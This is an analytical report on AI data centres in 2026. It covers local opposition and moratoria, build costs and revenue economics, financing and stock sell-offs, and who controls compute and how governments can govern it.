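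The first tests of data centres in orbit were tiny. In May 2025, China launched 12 computing satellites that together perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, as many as a few H100s. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100. SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027.

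## How far can local opposition slow construction?

Local opposition has stopped some data centres and delayed others, but so far it has probably had little effect on how much capacity the United States builds. It could matter a lot more from about 2028, because residents usually have to stop a project before construction starts, and most of the sites due to open in 2027 are already under construction.

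### What do residents object to?

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to data centres was highest in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%). Developers plan many of the new sites in these two regions, according to Radde's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026).

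Americans' opinion of data centres has worsened quickly. The figures below come from a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults, reported in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026).

| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
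| Life in the neighbourhood | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax income | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Other polls show different levels of opposition but the same upward trend. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports 61% opposition, up 12 points since the spring. Views of AI hardly changed over that time, so people seem to object to the buildings more than to the technology. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* also reports an August survey for the research service Heatmap Pro, in which 75% of registered voters were opposed. The share strongly in favour was 4%, down from 13% a year earlier.

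Good evidence supports the complaint about electricity bills in the area served by the grid operator PJM. Data centres' $6.5 billion share of one auction comes to about $100 for each of the region's 67 million residents, though businesses pay part of that. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs. Companies say they will cover their own costs, but regulators decide how much of the cost they are charged. Bills may not be the main reason for opposition. In Gallup's survey, 78% of people who worried about the environment were opposed, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The gap was much smaller between people who worried about the supply and price of energy (73%) and those who didn't (65%).

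Complaints about data centres' water use are weak nationally, because farms use far more, but they can be strong locally. A one-gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would use about as much water as 30,000 households. Air-cooled chillers avoid most of this water use but need more electricity.

Noise comes mainly from cooling fans and generators, and how much of it reaches nearby homes depends on the site. Many local limits use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched hums, so a data centre can comply and still disturb its neighbours. Air pollution is a serious concern where a site burns gas to generate its own power, as with the 41 turbines approved for Colossus 2. On-site generation can ease the complaint about bills, however, because the data centre needs less from the grid.

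People have started objecting to the loss of land fairly recently. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, but most planned ones are in rural areas. At about 730 acres per gigawatt, the planned data centres would take up very little of any state but a lot of a single township.

Residents are mostly right that there will be few permanent jobs. A one-gigawatt site takes about 2,500 people two years to build but far fewer to run, mainly technicians and guards. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* stresses the company's work with building unions and the openings for apprentices. Those openings are real, but most last only as long as construction does.

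Tax revenue could be worth more to a town than the jobs. If a one-gigawatt site cost $38 billion, a property tax of 0.5% would raise $190 million in the first year, and less in later years as the chips lost value. But states often waive taxes to attract data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion for the sales tax exemption in Texas. The Miami Herald reports that the governor of Illinois ordered a pause in that state's incentives from July 2026.

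### How can a town or state stop a project?

Zoning is the most direct tool. A developer who buys farmland usually needs the local council to rezone it for industry, and the council can refuse. If the council agrees, residents can sometimes overrule it or change the town's charter. In November 2026, voters in four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (MW), and voters in five others banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A 25 MW limit rules out the large campuses that companies use for training, but it would still allow a 20 MW site, which could run about 20,000 frontier agents.

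Environmental review is a slower way to oppose a project. An agency has to study a project's effects before it grants certain permits, and opponents can sue if the study leaves something out. If they win, the agency usually has to repeat the study. This rarely ends the project, but the delay can be long enough for the developer to lose its financing or its customer.

A moratorium is a temporary ban, normally meant to give officials time to write rules. States can also change what data centres pay. In July 2026, New Jersey passed a law creating a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a campaigners' press release. Higher rates or deposits will deter speculative developers more than companies like Google, because electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's costs.

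### New York's pause and the Stream project

New York was the first state to pause permits for large data centres. On June 4, 2026, its legislature passed a one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill at once, and on July 14 she issued a narrower order.

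DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order stops the state's environmental agency from deciding on certain permits for data centres of 50 MW or more. The bill would have set lower thresholds, starting at 1 MW for some rules. Hochul's order doesn't apply to applications that the agency had already accepted as complete, or to permits from local governments. It lasts until another agency finishes a statewide study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and noise levels. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline.

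By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to New York's grid. About a third of AEP Ohio's applicants controlled their land. If a similar share of New York's requests was serious, the order would affect around 4 GW. The delay may be shorter than the pause, because many of these projects would have spent the year waiting for grid studies anyway.

The developer Stream wants to build a data centre at STAMP, an industrial park in western New York beside the reservation of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026) gives the Nation's account of the dispute. In July 2025 the Nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the county's development agency over its approvals for the project. The agency withdrew the approvals that September, and the Nation dropped the case but kept the right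 to sue again. The developer then proposed a complex more than twice as large and closer to the Nation's woods. Opponents gave more than 17 hours of testimony and sent 3,500 written comments. In November 2026 the Nation said the new plan had still not been approved.

Hochul's order has not led Stream to withdraw. Just before she signed it, the hydrogen company Plug Power announced that it was selling Stream land at STAMP for $142 million. Plug Power's chief executive said the sale would go ahead, with a final deadline in March (Ashley 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*).

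The Nation wants Hochul to stop the project permanently. It argues that building at STAMP violates a 1794 treaty that guarantees the "free use and enjoyment" of its lands. *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back* (Ironcloud, 2026) criticises the moratorium for giving an appearance of accountability without structural change. The criticism seems fair for this project. The lawsuit and protests have delayed it by more than a year, but the developer has returned with a bigger plan, and the order doesn't prevent the state from approving that plan later.

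### What the November elections changed

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 41 local measures on November 3, and data centres lost all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. The result is less decisive than the count suggests, because some of the Illinois measures were only advisory and some Ohio towns acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there.

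The state elections probably matter more. Virginia, Texas and Georgia have the most planned data centres, according to Hatfield, and Texas and Georgia have elected governors who have called for a pause. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants a statewide pause, and Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates utilities. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that Texas has paused permits for large data centres. A long pause there would hold up much more capacity than New York's, but it is harder for a governor to defend a pause to construction unions and landowners than for a candidate to call for one.

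A national moratorium is unlikely for now. Particle.news' *Pew Survey Shows Rising Public Opposition to Data Centers* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has said he will introduce a bill for one. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump supports data centres and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Investigations are more likely. Senator Ed Markey has already said that technology executives should expect many subpoenas.

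### What companies offer, and what holds them to it

Two days after the elections, OpenAI published a "National Community Compact" and policy proposals for what it now calls compute campuses. The brand strategist Allen Adamson told Fortune that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse" (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*). OpenAI says it was working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*). That is plausible, since the possible name change had been reported by November 2.

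Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) quotes OpenAI's main promises. The company will pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure it needs, and will provide financial guarantees in case it cancels or shrinks a project. It will publish each site's water and electricity use, along with independent noise studies before opening and every year afterwards. It will not make public officials sign non-disclosure agreements, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. These promises address most of the complaints about bills, water and noise, but would do less for people who object to losing farmland or living near a gas plant.

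The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, but OpenAI has mostly used other companies' sites. For example, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) lists Oracle as the owner of the Abilene campus. OpenAI has promised a separate local compact in Ohio, where SB Energy is developing a large site for it. That compact is to include yearly reports on hiring, water and energy.

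A company that breaks a public pledge damages its reputation but usually faces few other consequences. The pledge on energy costs by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, which Trump announced, is nonbinding. A town can make the same kinds of promises enforceable by writing them into a development contract or the conditions of a permit, with penalties for missing them. It has the most bargaining power before it approves the project. Hochul's order tells a state agency to help towns negotiate such terms, including local hiring and investment funds.

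### How much capacity has opposition delayed?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that moratoria have less effect than people think. They point out that the largest cloud companies are starting more construction than ever, and that companies signed nearly $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases in the first nine and a half months of 2026. This is good evidence about 2027 but weaker evidence about later years, because a zoning board can still block a data centre after a company has signed a lease for it.

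Heatmap Pro found that developers cancelled at least 25 data centre projects, totalling at least 4.7 GW, in 2025 after local opposition. That is about a fifth of the 26 GW that Goldman Sachs expects the United States to add in 2027, but the comparison overstates the loss because the cancelled projects would have opened over several years, some would have failed anyway, and some developers have probably built elsewhere. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, reported that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025.

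AIAIAI.FYI lists eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, alongside 96 large AI sites that are running or under construction. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the 96 include foreign sites and only projects that reached construction, and a list checked by hand will miss many projects that failed early.

The long-term effect of local opposition depends heavily on whether it stops, postpones or moves projects. Suppose the country would otherwise add 26 GW a year, and opposition affects 20% of that capacity, a share invented for illustration.

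| What happens to the affected projects | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cancel them | 5 GW | 16 GW |
| They open a year late | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| They move to another US site and open six months late | 3 GW | 3 GW |

At about a kilowatt per agent, 16 GW could run 16 million frontier agents. Postponing projects means a few million fewer agents can run at any one time, but it doesn't slow growth after the first year unless the delays keep getting longer.

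Any of these effects would take years to show up, because a site typically opens about 18 months after land clearing starts, and planning comes before that. The bans that Ohio towns passed in November 2026 will therefore mostly affect sites that would have opened in 2028 or later. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could be right that 2027 will be a record year. Opposition could still cut construction sharply by 2030 if Texas and Georgia adopt long pauses and developers run out of towns willing to take their projects.

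## Would the work pay for the data centres?

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $44 billion to build, and its owner has to earn roughly $8 billion to $14 billion a year to recover the money. Agents could probably earn that on tasks they do well, since the hardware for an hour of a frontier agent's time costs about a dollar. It is much less certain that customers will want enough of this work to use all the chips companies are buying.

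### What one gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The table divides the $14 billion using percentages from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The smaller rows are approximate because they combine two estimates.

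| Part | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network equipment | $30 billion |
| Generators and turbines | $2.6 billion |
| Transformers | $2.2 billion |
| Backup power | $1.8 billion |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion |
| Buildings, land, labour and other equipment | $5.6 billion |

Other totals are fairly close. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 came to about $38 billion per gigawatt, and The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated up to $50 billion.

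The $30 billion could fall if chips became easier to get. Bernstein estimates that chip factories and memory makers each receive only about $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt, so a large part of the price is probably profit for chip designers such as Nvidia. But memory has become more expensive since that estimate.

Running costs are small by comparison. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that a site uses 71% of its IT power on average, that cooling and losses add another 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is then about $590 million a year. If staff, maintenance, tax and insurance cost as much again, which is a guess, the total is about $1.2 billion.

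### How much does it have to earn?

The owner has to recover the cost of the equipment, with interest, before it wears out or becomes obsolete. If r is the interest rate and n is the lifetime in years, equal yearly payments come to:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table below uses two interest rates from a $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that most of the lenders have a guarantee from the chip supplier Broadcom and receive 5.75%, while those without one receive 8.5%. The table also uses two chip lifetimes, three years and the six years that Google's parent company, Alphabet, generally uses for servers in its accounts. It includes running costs and assumes that everything except the computing hardware lasts 20 years.

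| Chip lifetime | 5.75% interest | 8.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $13.6 billion a year | $14.4 billion a year |
| Six years | $8.4 billion a year | $9.3 billion a year |

Halving the chips' lifetime adds about $5 billion a year, while the higher interest rate adds less than $1 billion. Epoch AI's own model gives similar results: $8.5 billion a year in its main case, $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. An owner charging the rent that Pandey and colleagues assumed, $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, would profit if the chips lasted six years but lose money if they lasted three.

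Chips can work for much longer than three years, and rents for the 2022 H100 generation were still rising in early 2026. But owners may replace working chips early if power is scarce, because newer ones can do much more with the same grid connection. Six years of use therefore seems optimistic for chips that run the largest models, though they could later run smaller models.

### An hour of AI work and an hour's wage

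At 1.87 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt of IT power can supply about 535,000 GB300s. The next table shows the lowest and highest yearly costs divided by the hours of agent time those chips could provide if they ran agents constantly.

| Agents per chip | At $8.4 billion a year | At $14.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frontier, low) | $1.80 an hour | $3.10 an hour |
| 2.5 (frontier, middle) | $0.72 an hour | $1.23 an hour |
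| 5 (frontier, high) | $0.36 an hour | $0.62 an hour |
| 57.5 (efficient) | $0.03 an hour | $0.05 an hour |

On METR's software tasks, an hour of agent time would replace between 0.07 and 2.2 hours of a person's work. With 2.5 agents per chip, the hardware would cost between 33 cents and $17 for each hour of human work replaced. If only 20% of the chips served paying customers and had to cover the cost of the rest, the cost would rise to between $1.70 and $86. The top of that range is as much as many software engineers earn an hour.

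Epoch AI gave a simpler example in 2025, based on prices. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour spent fixing some code. At $10 per million output tokens, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needs for such a task would cost $1 to $10. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, the same number of tokens would cost $4 to $40, although a newer model may need fewer. The example leaves out the cost of the text the model reads, which can add a lot in a long session, even with a discount for cached text.

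The saving shrinks further when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent costs $5 per task, an engineer on $75 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result, and 40% of the tasks have to be done again by hand. The checking costs $12.50 and the repeated work averages $30, so each task costs $47.50. The company saves 37% compared with using the engineer alone, rather than the 93% it would save if the agent's price were the only cost. The agent would save nothing on work that people do for $5 an hour.

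### What AI companies earn now

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of compute and annualised revenue of about $21 billion, or about $11 billion a year per gigawatt. That is within the range needed to pay for a data centre, but leaves little or nothing for staff and other costs.

Anthropic's more recent figures look better. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its revenue had reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cautions that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that Anthropic made its first profit, while OpenAI's loss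 grew faster than its revenue.

It is harder to tell whether future data centres will pay for themselves, because the industry plans to add so many. In October 2026 Li and Bye calculated what the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could earn. If 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading model developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

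The chips could pay for themselves with less than $2.6 trillion in revenue. The 33 million GB300s implied by Li and Bye's estimate would use about 62 GW of IT power, so the yearly cost from the earlier table would be $520 billion to $890 billion. Revenue of $1 trillion would cover that. Model developers also wouldn't have to cover the whole cost, since Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Companies such as Google and Meta use much of the rest to run their other products, which also bring in revenue.

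However, the $1 trillion forecast may be too high. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year. If that rate tripled each year, it would reach only about $450 billion by the end of 2027. Growth already showed possible signs of slowing in 2026, according to You and Bye. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again.

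### What if prices keep falling?

Li and Bye's higher figures depend on current prices, the weakest part of the calculation. These figures imply revenue of $42 billion to $86 billion per gigawatt of chips, including chips that earn nothing. That is four to eight times what OpenAI earned per gigawatt at the end of 2025. Margins that large would give competitors plenty of room to cut prices.

AI prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's report *The plunging price of thought* found that the cost of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has dropped by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. That is faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

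But few customers keep buying the same level of performance. Many move to better models, which often cost about as much as the old ones did or more, so the average price per token falls more slowly. If the number of tokens grows tenfold a year and revenue grows fivefold, the average price halves each year. This comparison is rough because the token counts cover all providers, while the revenue figures mainly cover two.

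The table applies three rates of decline to Li and Bye's figures from October 2026 to the end of 2027, assuming that the chips do the same amount of work in each case.

| Fall in price | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | $2.6 to $5.3 trillion |
| Twofold a year | $1.1 to $2.2 trillion |
| 13-fold a year | $0.1 to $0.2 trillion |

The last row, in which revenue falls far short of the cost of the chips, is too pessimistic, because prices have fallen partly for reasons that let each chip do more work. If a new model does a task with one-thirteenth of the compute, a chip can complete 13 times as many tasks and earn as much as before at one-thirteenth of the price. The owner loses money only if customers don't want 13 times as many tasks, or if competition cuts prices faster than efficiency improves.

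The rent for a chip is therefore a better guide to a data centre's income than the price of a token. In early 2026, chip rents were rising while the price of a fixed level of performance was falling quickly, so customers were evidently finding uses for the extra output.

### Shortage or glut?

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing capacity. The number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year. With the newer estimate of 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, this ratio would still roughly double every year.

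Agents are a large part of the reason. Quartz cites a Stanford study in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning. Use could also grow much further. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each, while only around 47% of developers in a mid-2025 survey used AI every day.

Companies ran short of capacity in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. In late October, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In a long shortage, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. This would benefit anyone who already owned a data centre.

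However, token counts overstate demand for compute. Many tokens come from small models, and most of an agent's tokens are cached text. A calculation by Epoch AI in May suggested that Nvidia's newest chips alone could have produced all the world's tokens by running a model the size of Kimi K2.6, provided contexts were not too long. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, but no customer pays for that use.

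There are also some signs of weaker demand. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after corporate customers became more cautious and moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models, according to The Next Web. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Some of the missing revenue may have gone to Anthropic or Google, so OpenAI's results don't show that the whole market has stopped growing.

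More efficient agents could also cause a glut. If customers decided that an efficient model, which needs about one twenty-third of the chips, was good enough for most of their work, demand for chips could fall sharply even as agents did more.

A shortage of capacity describes most of 2026 better than a glut does. The risk of a glut is greater in late 2027, because companies have to order capacity long before they know how much they can sell. They will have ordered much of the capacity that opens that year when revenue was growing fivefold. Slow construction would reduce the risk by keeping some chips out of use. A shortage and a glut could also occur together, with too few new chips for the best models and more old chips than anyone wants to rent.

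### Who is paying for construction?

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $730 billion would pay for about 17 GW of AI data centres, though some of the money goes on other things.

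The chips in Li and Bye's estimate and the data centres to hold them would cost about $2.7 trillion. If Fitzgerald is right, the four companies will spend about $1.7 trillion in 2026 and 2027, so the remaining $1 trillion or so would have to come from other companies or from spending in 2025.

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* describes an Epoch AI analysis of the four companies and Oracle, which found that spending was growing about 70% a year and cash from operations 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta did spend more than they took in.

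They have made up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. Large cloud companies issued an average of $20 billion in bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the investor Tunguz, who expects $159 billion in 2026. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares. Oracle has less room to borrow. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company spent 174% of its operating cash flow on equipment and buildings in its 2026 financial year, and that its credit rating is one notch above junk.

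Model developers mostly rent their capacity, and others borrow to build it. In the Anthropic deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and must cover most investors' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion. Separate companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres for Anthropic, with partial guarantees from Google.

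These deals allowed a company with less than $9 billion in yearly revenue to start a $50 billion building programme, and in August Epoch AI concluded from them that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The deals also concentrate risk, because Broadcom and Google earn money when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. A collapse in demand would reduce their sales just as their guarantees fell due. A five-year lease would also leave Anthropic paying for obsolete chips if better ones replaced them after three years.

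### What the fall in AI shares shows

AI shares fell several times between October and December 2026, for different reasons. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% on October 29 because its total revenue and profit missed expectations and investors worried about slower growth in search. The shares fell although Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled.

A week later the fall spread across the industry. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked this to the elections two days earlier, when voters in many places had rejected data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) also mentions worries about financing and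 returns on AI spending. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk.

On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%. Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The day before, senators had questioned Huang about chips suspected of reaching unintended buyers. News that OpenAI's revenue was flat came out at about the same time.

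The falls in share prices show that investors have become less confident in the future profits of AI companies. They are poor evidence about whether agents' work is worth its cost, since bans on construction, a late filing and slow growth in search have little to do with that question. Limits on construction could help existing data centres by making capacity scarcer, so if investors had feared only such limits, shares in companies that already own sites with power should have fallen less than the rest. Shares in Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, which run such sites, each fell more than 14% on November 5. Limits could also block these companies' expansion plans, but the size of the drop suggests that investors were worried about demand or financing as well. OpenAI's revenue is more direct evidence of weak demand than any share price.

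Lower share prices could still slow construction by making money harder to raise. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and depends heavily on borrowing, would be hurt by a loss of confidence much sooner than Microsoft. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record in November. Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage, since a rise from 5.75% to 8.5% would add only 6% to 10% to the yearly cost of a gigawatt. The damage would be much greater if lenders refused to finance new sites at all.

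Existing data centres would probably keep running even in a severe glut. Once the chips are installed, the owner gains by using them as long as customers pay more than the running costs, about $1.2 billion a year per gigawatt, or 10 cents an hour for each frontier agent. If the owner went bankrupt, a new one could buy the site cheaply and charge less. A financial crash would therefore slow the growth of the AI workforce but make existing agents cheaper to hire.

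## Who controls compute, and what can a government do about it?

A handful of technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, and some of the leading model developers rent from them. Governments have leverage over both groups because the chips are expensive, easy to count and made in very few factories. But most current rules cover who may buy chips or how much compute a developer used to train a model. Hardly any limit how many agents a company may run.

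### Owners and tenants

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic also rents from xAI, a direct competitor. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Colossus site and part of the second.

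The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or not.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
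| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the three companies used 22% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and their share was 30%. Epoch AI's range of 20% to 30% comes from these two cases. Adding the two labs inside Google and Meta raises the share to between 38% and 51%.

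Much of the remaining compute runs systems that few people would call an AI workforce. Meta, for example, uses chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Other chips run smaller companies' models, or models for images, biology and robotics.

The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is probably growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and reaching that share would require the rest of the industry to give up chips that now earn money. But the two companies could run a very large AI workforce with less than 80%. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW,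 and 44% of it ran frontier agents around the clock, those agents would work as many hours as about 22 million full-time employees, roughly ten times the staff of the world's largest employer.

### Why control of an AI workforce matters

An employer has to pay its staff and needs them to cooperate. Employees can strike, resign, talk to a journalist or refuse an order they think is illegal. An agent does what its developer trained it to do and what its operator tells it, within limits the developer sets. If agents did most of a company's work, most of the money now spent on wages would go to the owners of models and chips, and the company would have far fewer people whose refusal could stop it.

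The same applies to governments, where the danger is greater. A government that wants to spy on its citizens or rig an election needs thousands of officials to help. With enough capable AI agents, it might need only a few people and a data centre. It would also depend less on citizens' work for its income, so it would have less reason to care what they want.

Organisations that control compute also influence research. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they decide what developers build and test. A university can't check a claim about a very large model if it can't afford to run the model.

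How far this goes depends mostly on competition. If five companies offer similar agents, none of them can charge much more than its costs, and most of the benefit goes to customers. The 2025 figures are fairly reassuring, since no developer had much more than a tenth of the world's running compute. Developers that rent compute also depend on the companies they rent from, which could refuse to renew a lease. That is a weak check, because Amazon and Google earn a lot of money from Anthropic and would be slow to turn it away. Competition between companies does nothing to stop a government from misusing its own agents.

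### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) made the founding argument for compute governance. It argues that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable (someone can deny it to a particular user), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

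Large sites are **detectable**. Epoch AI can estimate the power of a campus from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and a government can also ask the local utility. Agents are harder to detect. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A 20 MW site with 20,000 agents looks much like any other data centre. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so a government could find most of a big workforce, but not all of it.

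Compute is excludable, meaning that a government can deny others access to it. American export controls have kept most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese companies have still used many through smuggling and rental.

Compute is quantifiable in that a regulator can count chips and look up their speed, but it is much harder to work out how many AI agents those chips can run. On one benchmark, a GB300 served about 40 times as many agents as an H200, though it has only about two and a half times the computing power. A limit written in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, would therefore treat two very different workforces as equal.

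**Concentrated supply.** This property has lasted best. TSMC still makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. China is building its own supply chain, but Huawei still produces only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

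*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-centred rules persist because they fit the way governments already enforce export controls, since inspectors can find a chip and officials can license it. This is partly true, but an enforceable rule has some value even if it measures the danger badly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sastry and colleagues' warning about the main problem with such rules, which is that training becomes cheaper and more decentralised each year, and "consequently somewhat less governable".

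The table lists the main tools and the most important rules in the United States, the European Union and China.

| Tool | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Advanced chips to China and many other countries | Dual-use goods, including some of ASML's machines | Some chipmaking materials |
| Chip location checks | Bill in Congress | No known rule | No known rule |
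| Customer checks by clouds | Through export rules | No known rule for AI compute | Users must register under their real names |
| Reporting | State laws, such as California's | Large models, and data centres' energy use | Public AI services must register |
| Licences for large sites | Ordinary building and environmental permits | Ordinary permits | Ordinary permits and energy reviews |
| Training thresholds | 10^26 operations in California | 10^25 operations | No known rule |
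| Taxes on compute | 25% of some sales to China | No known rule | No known rule |
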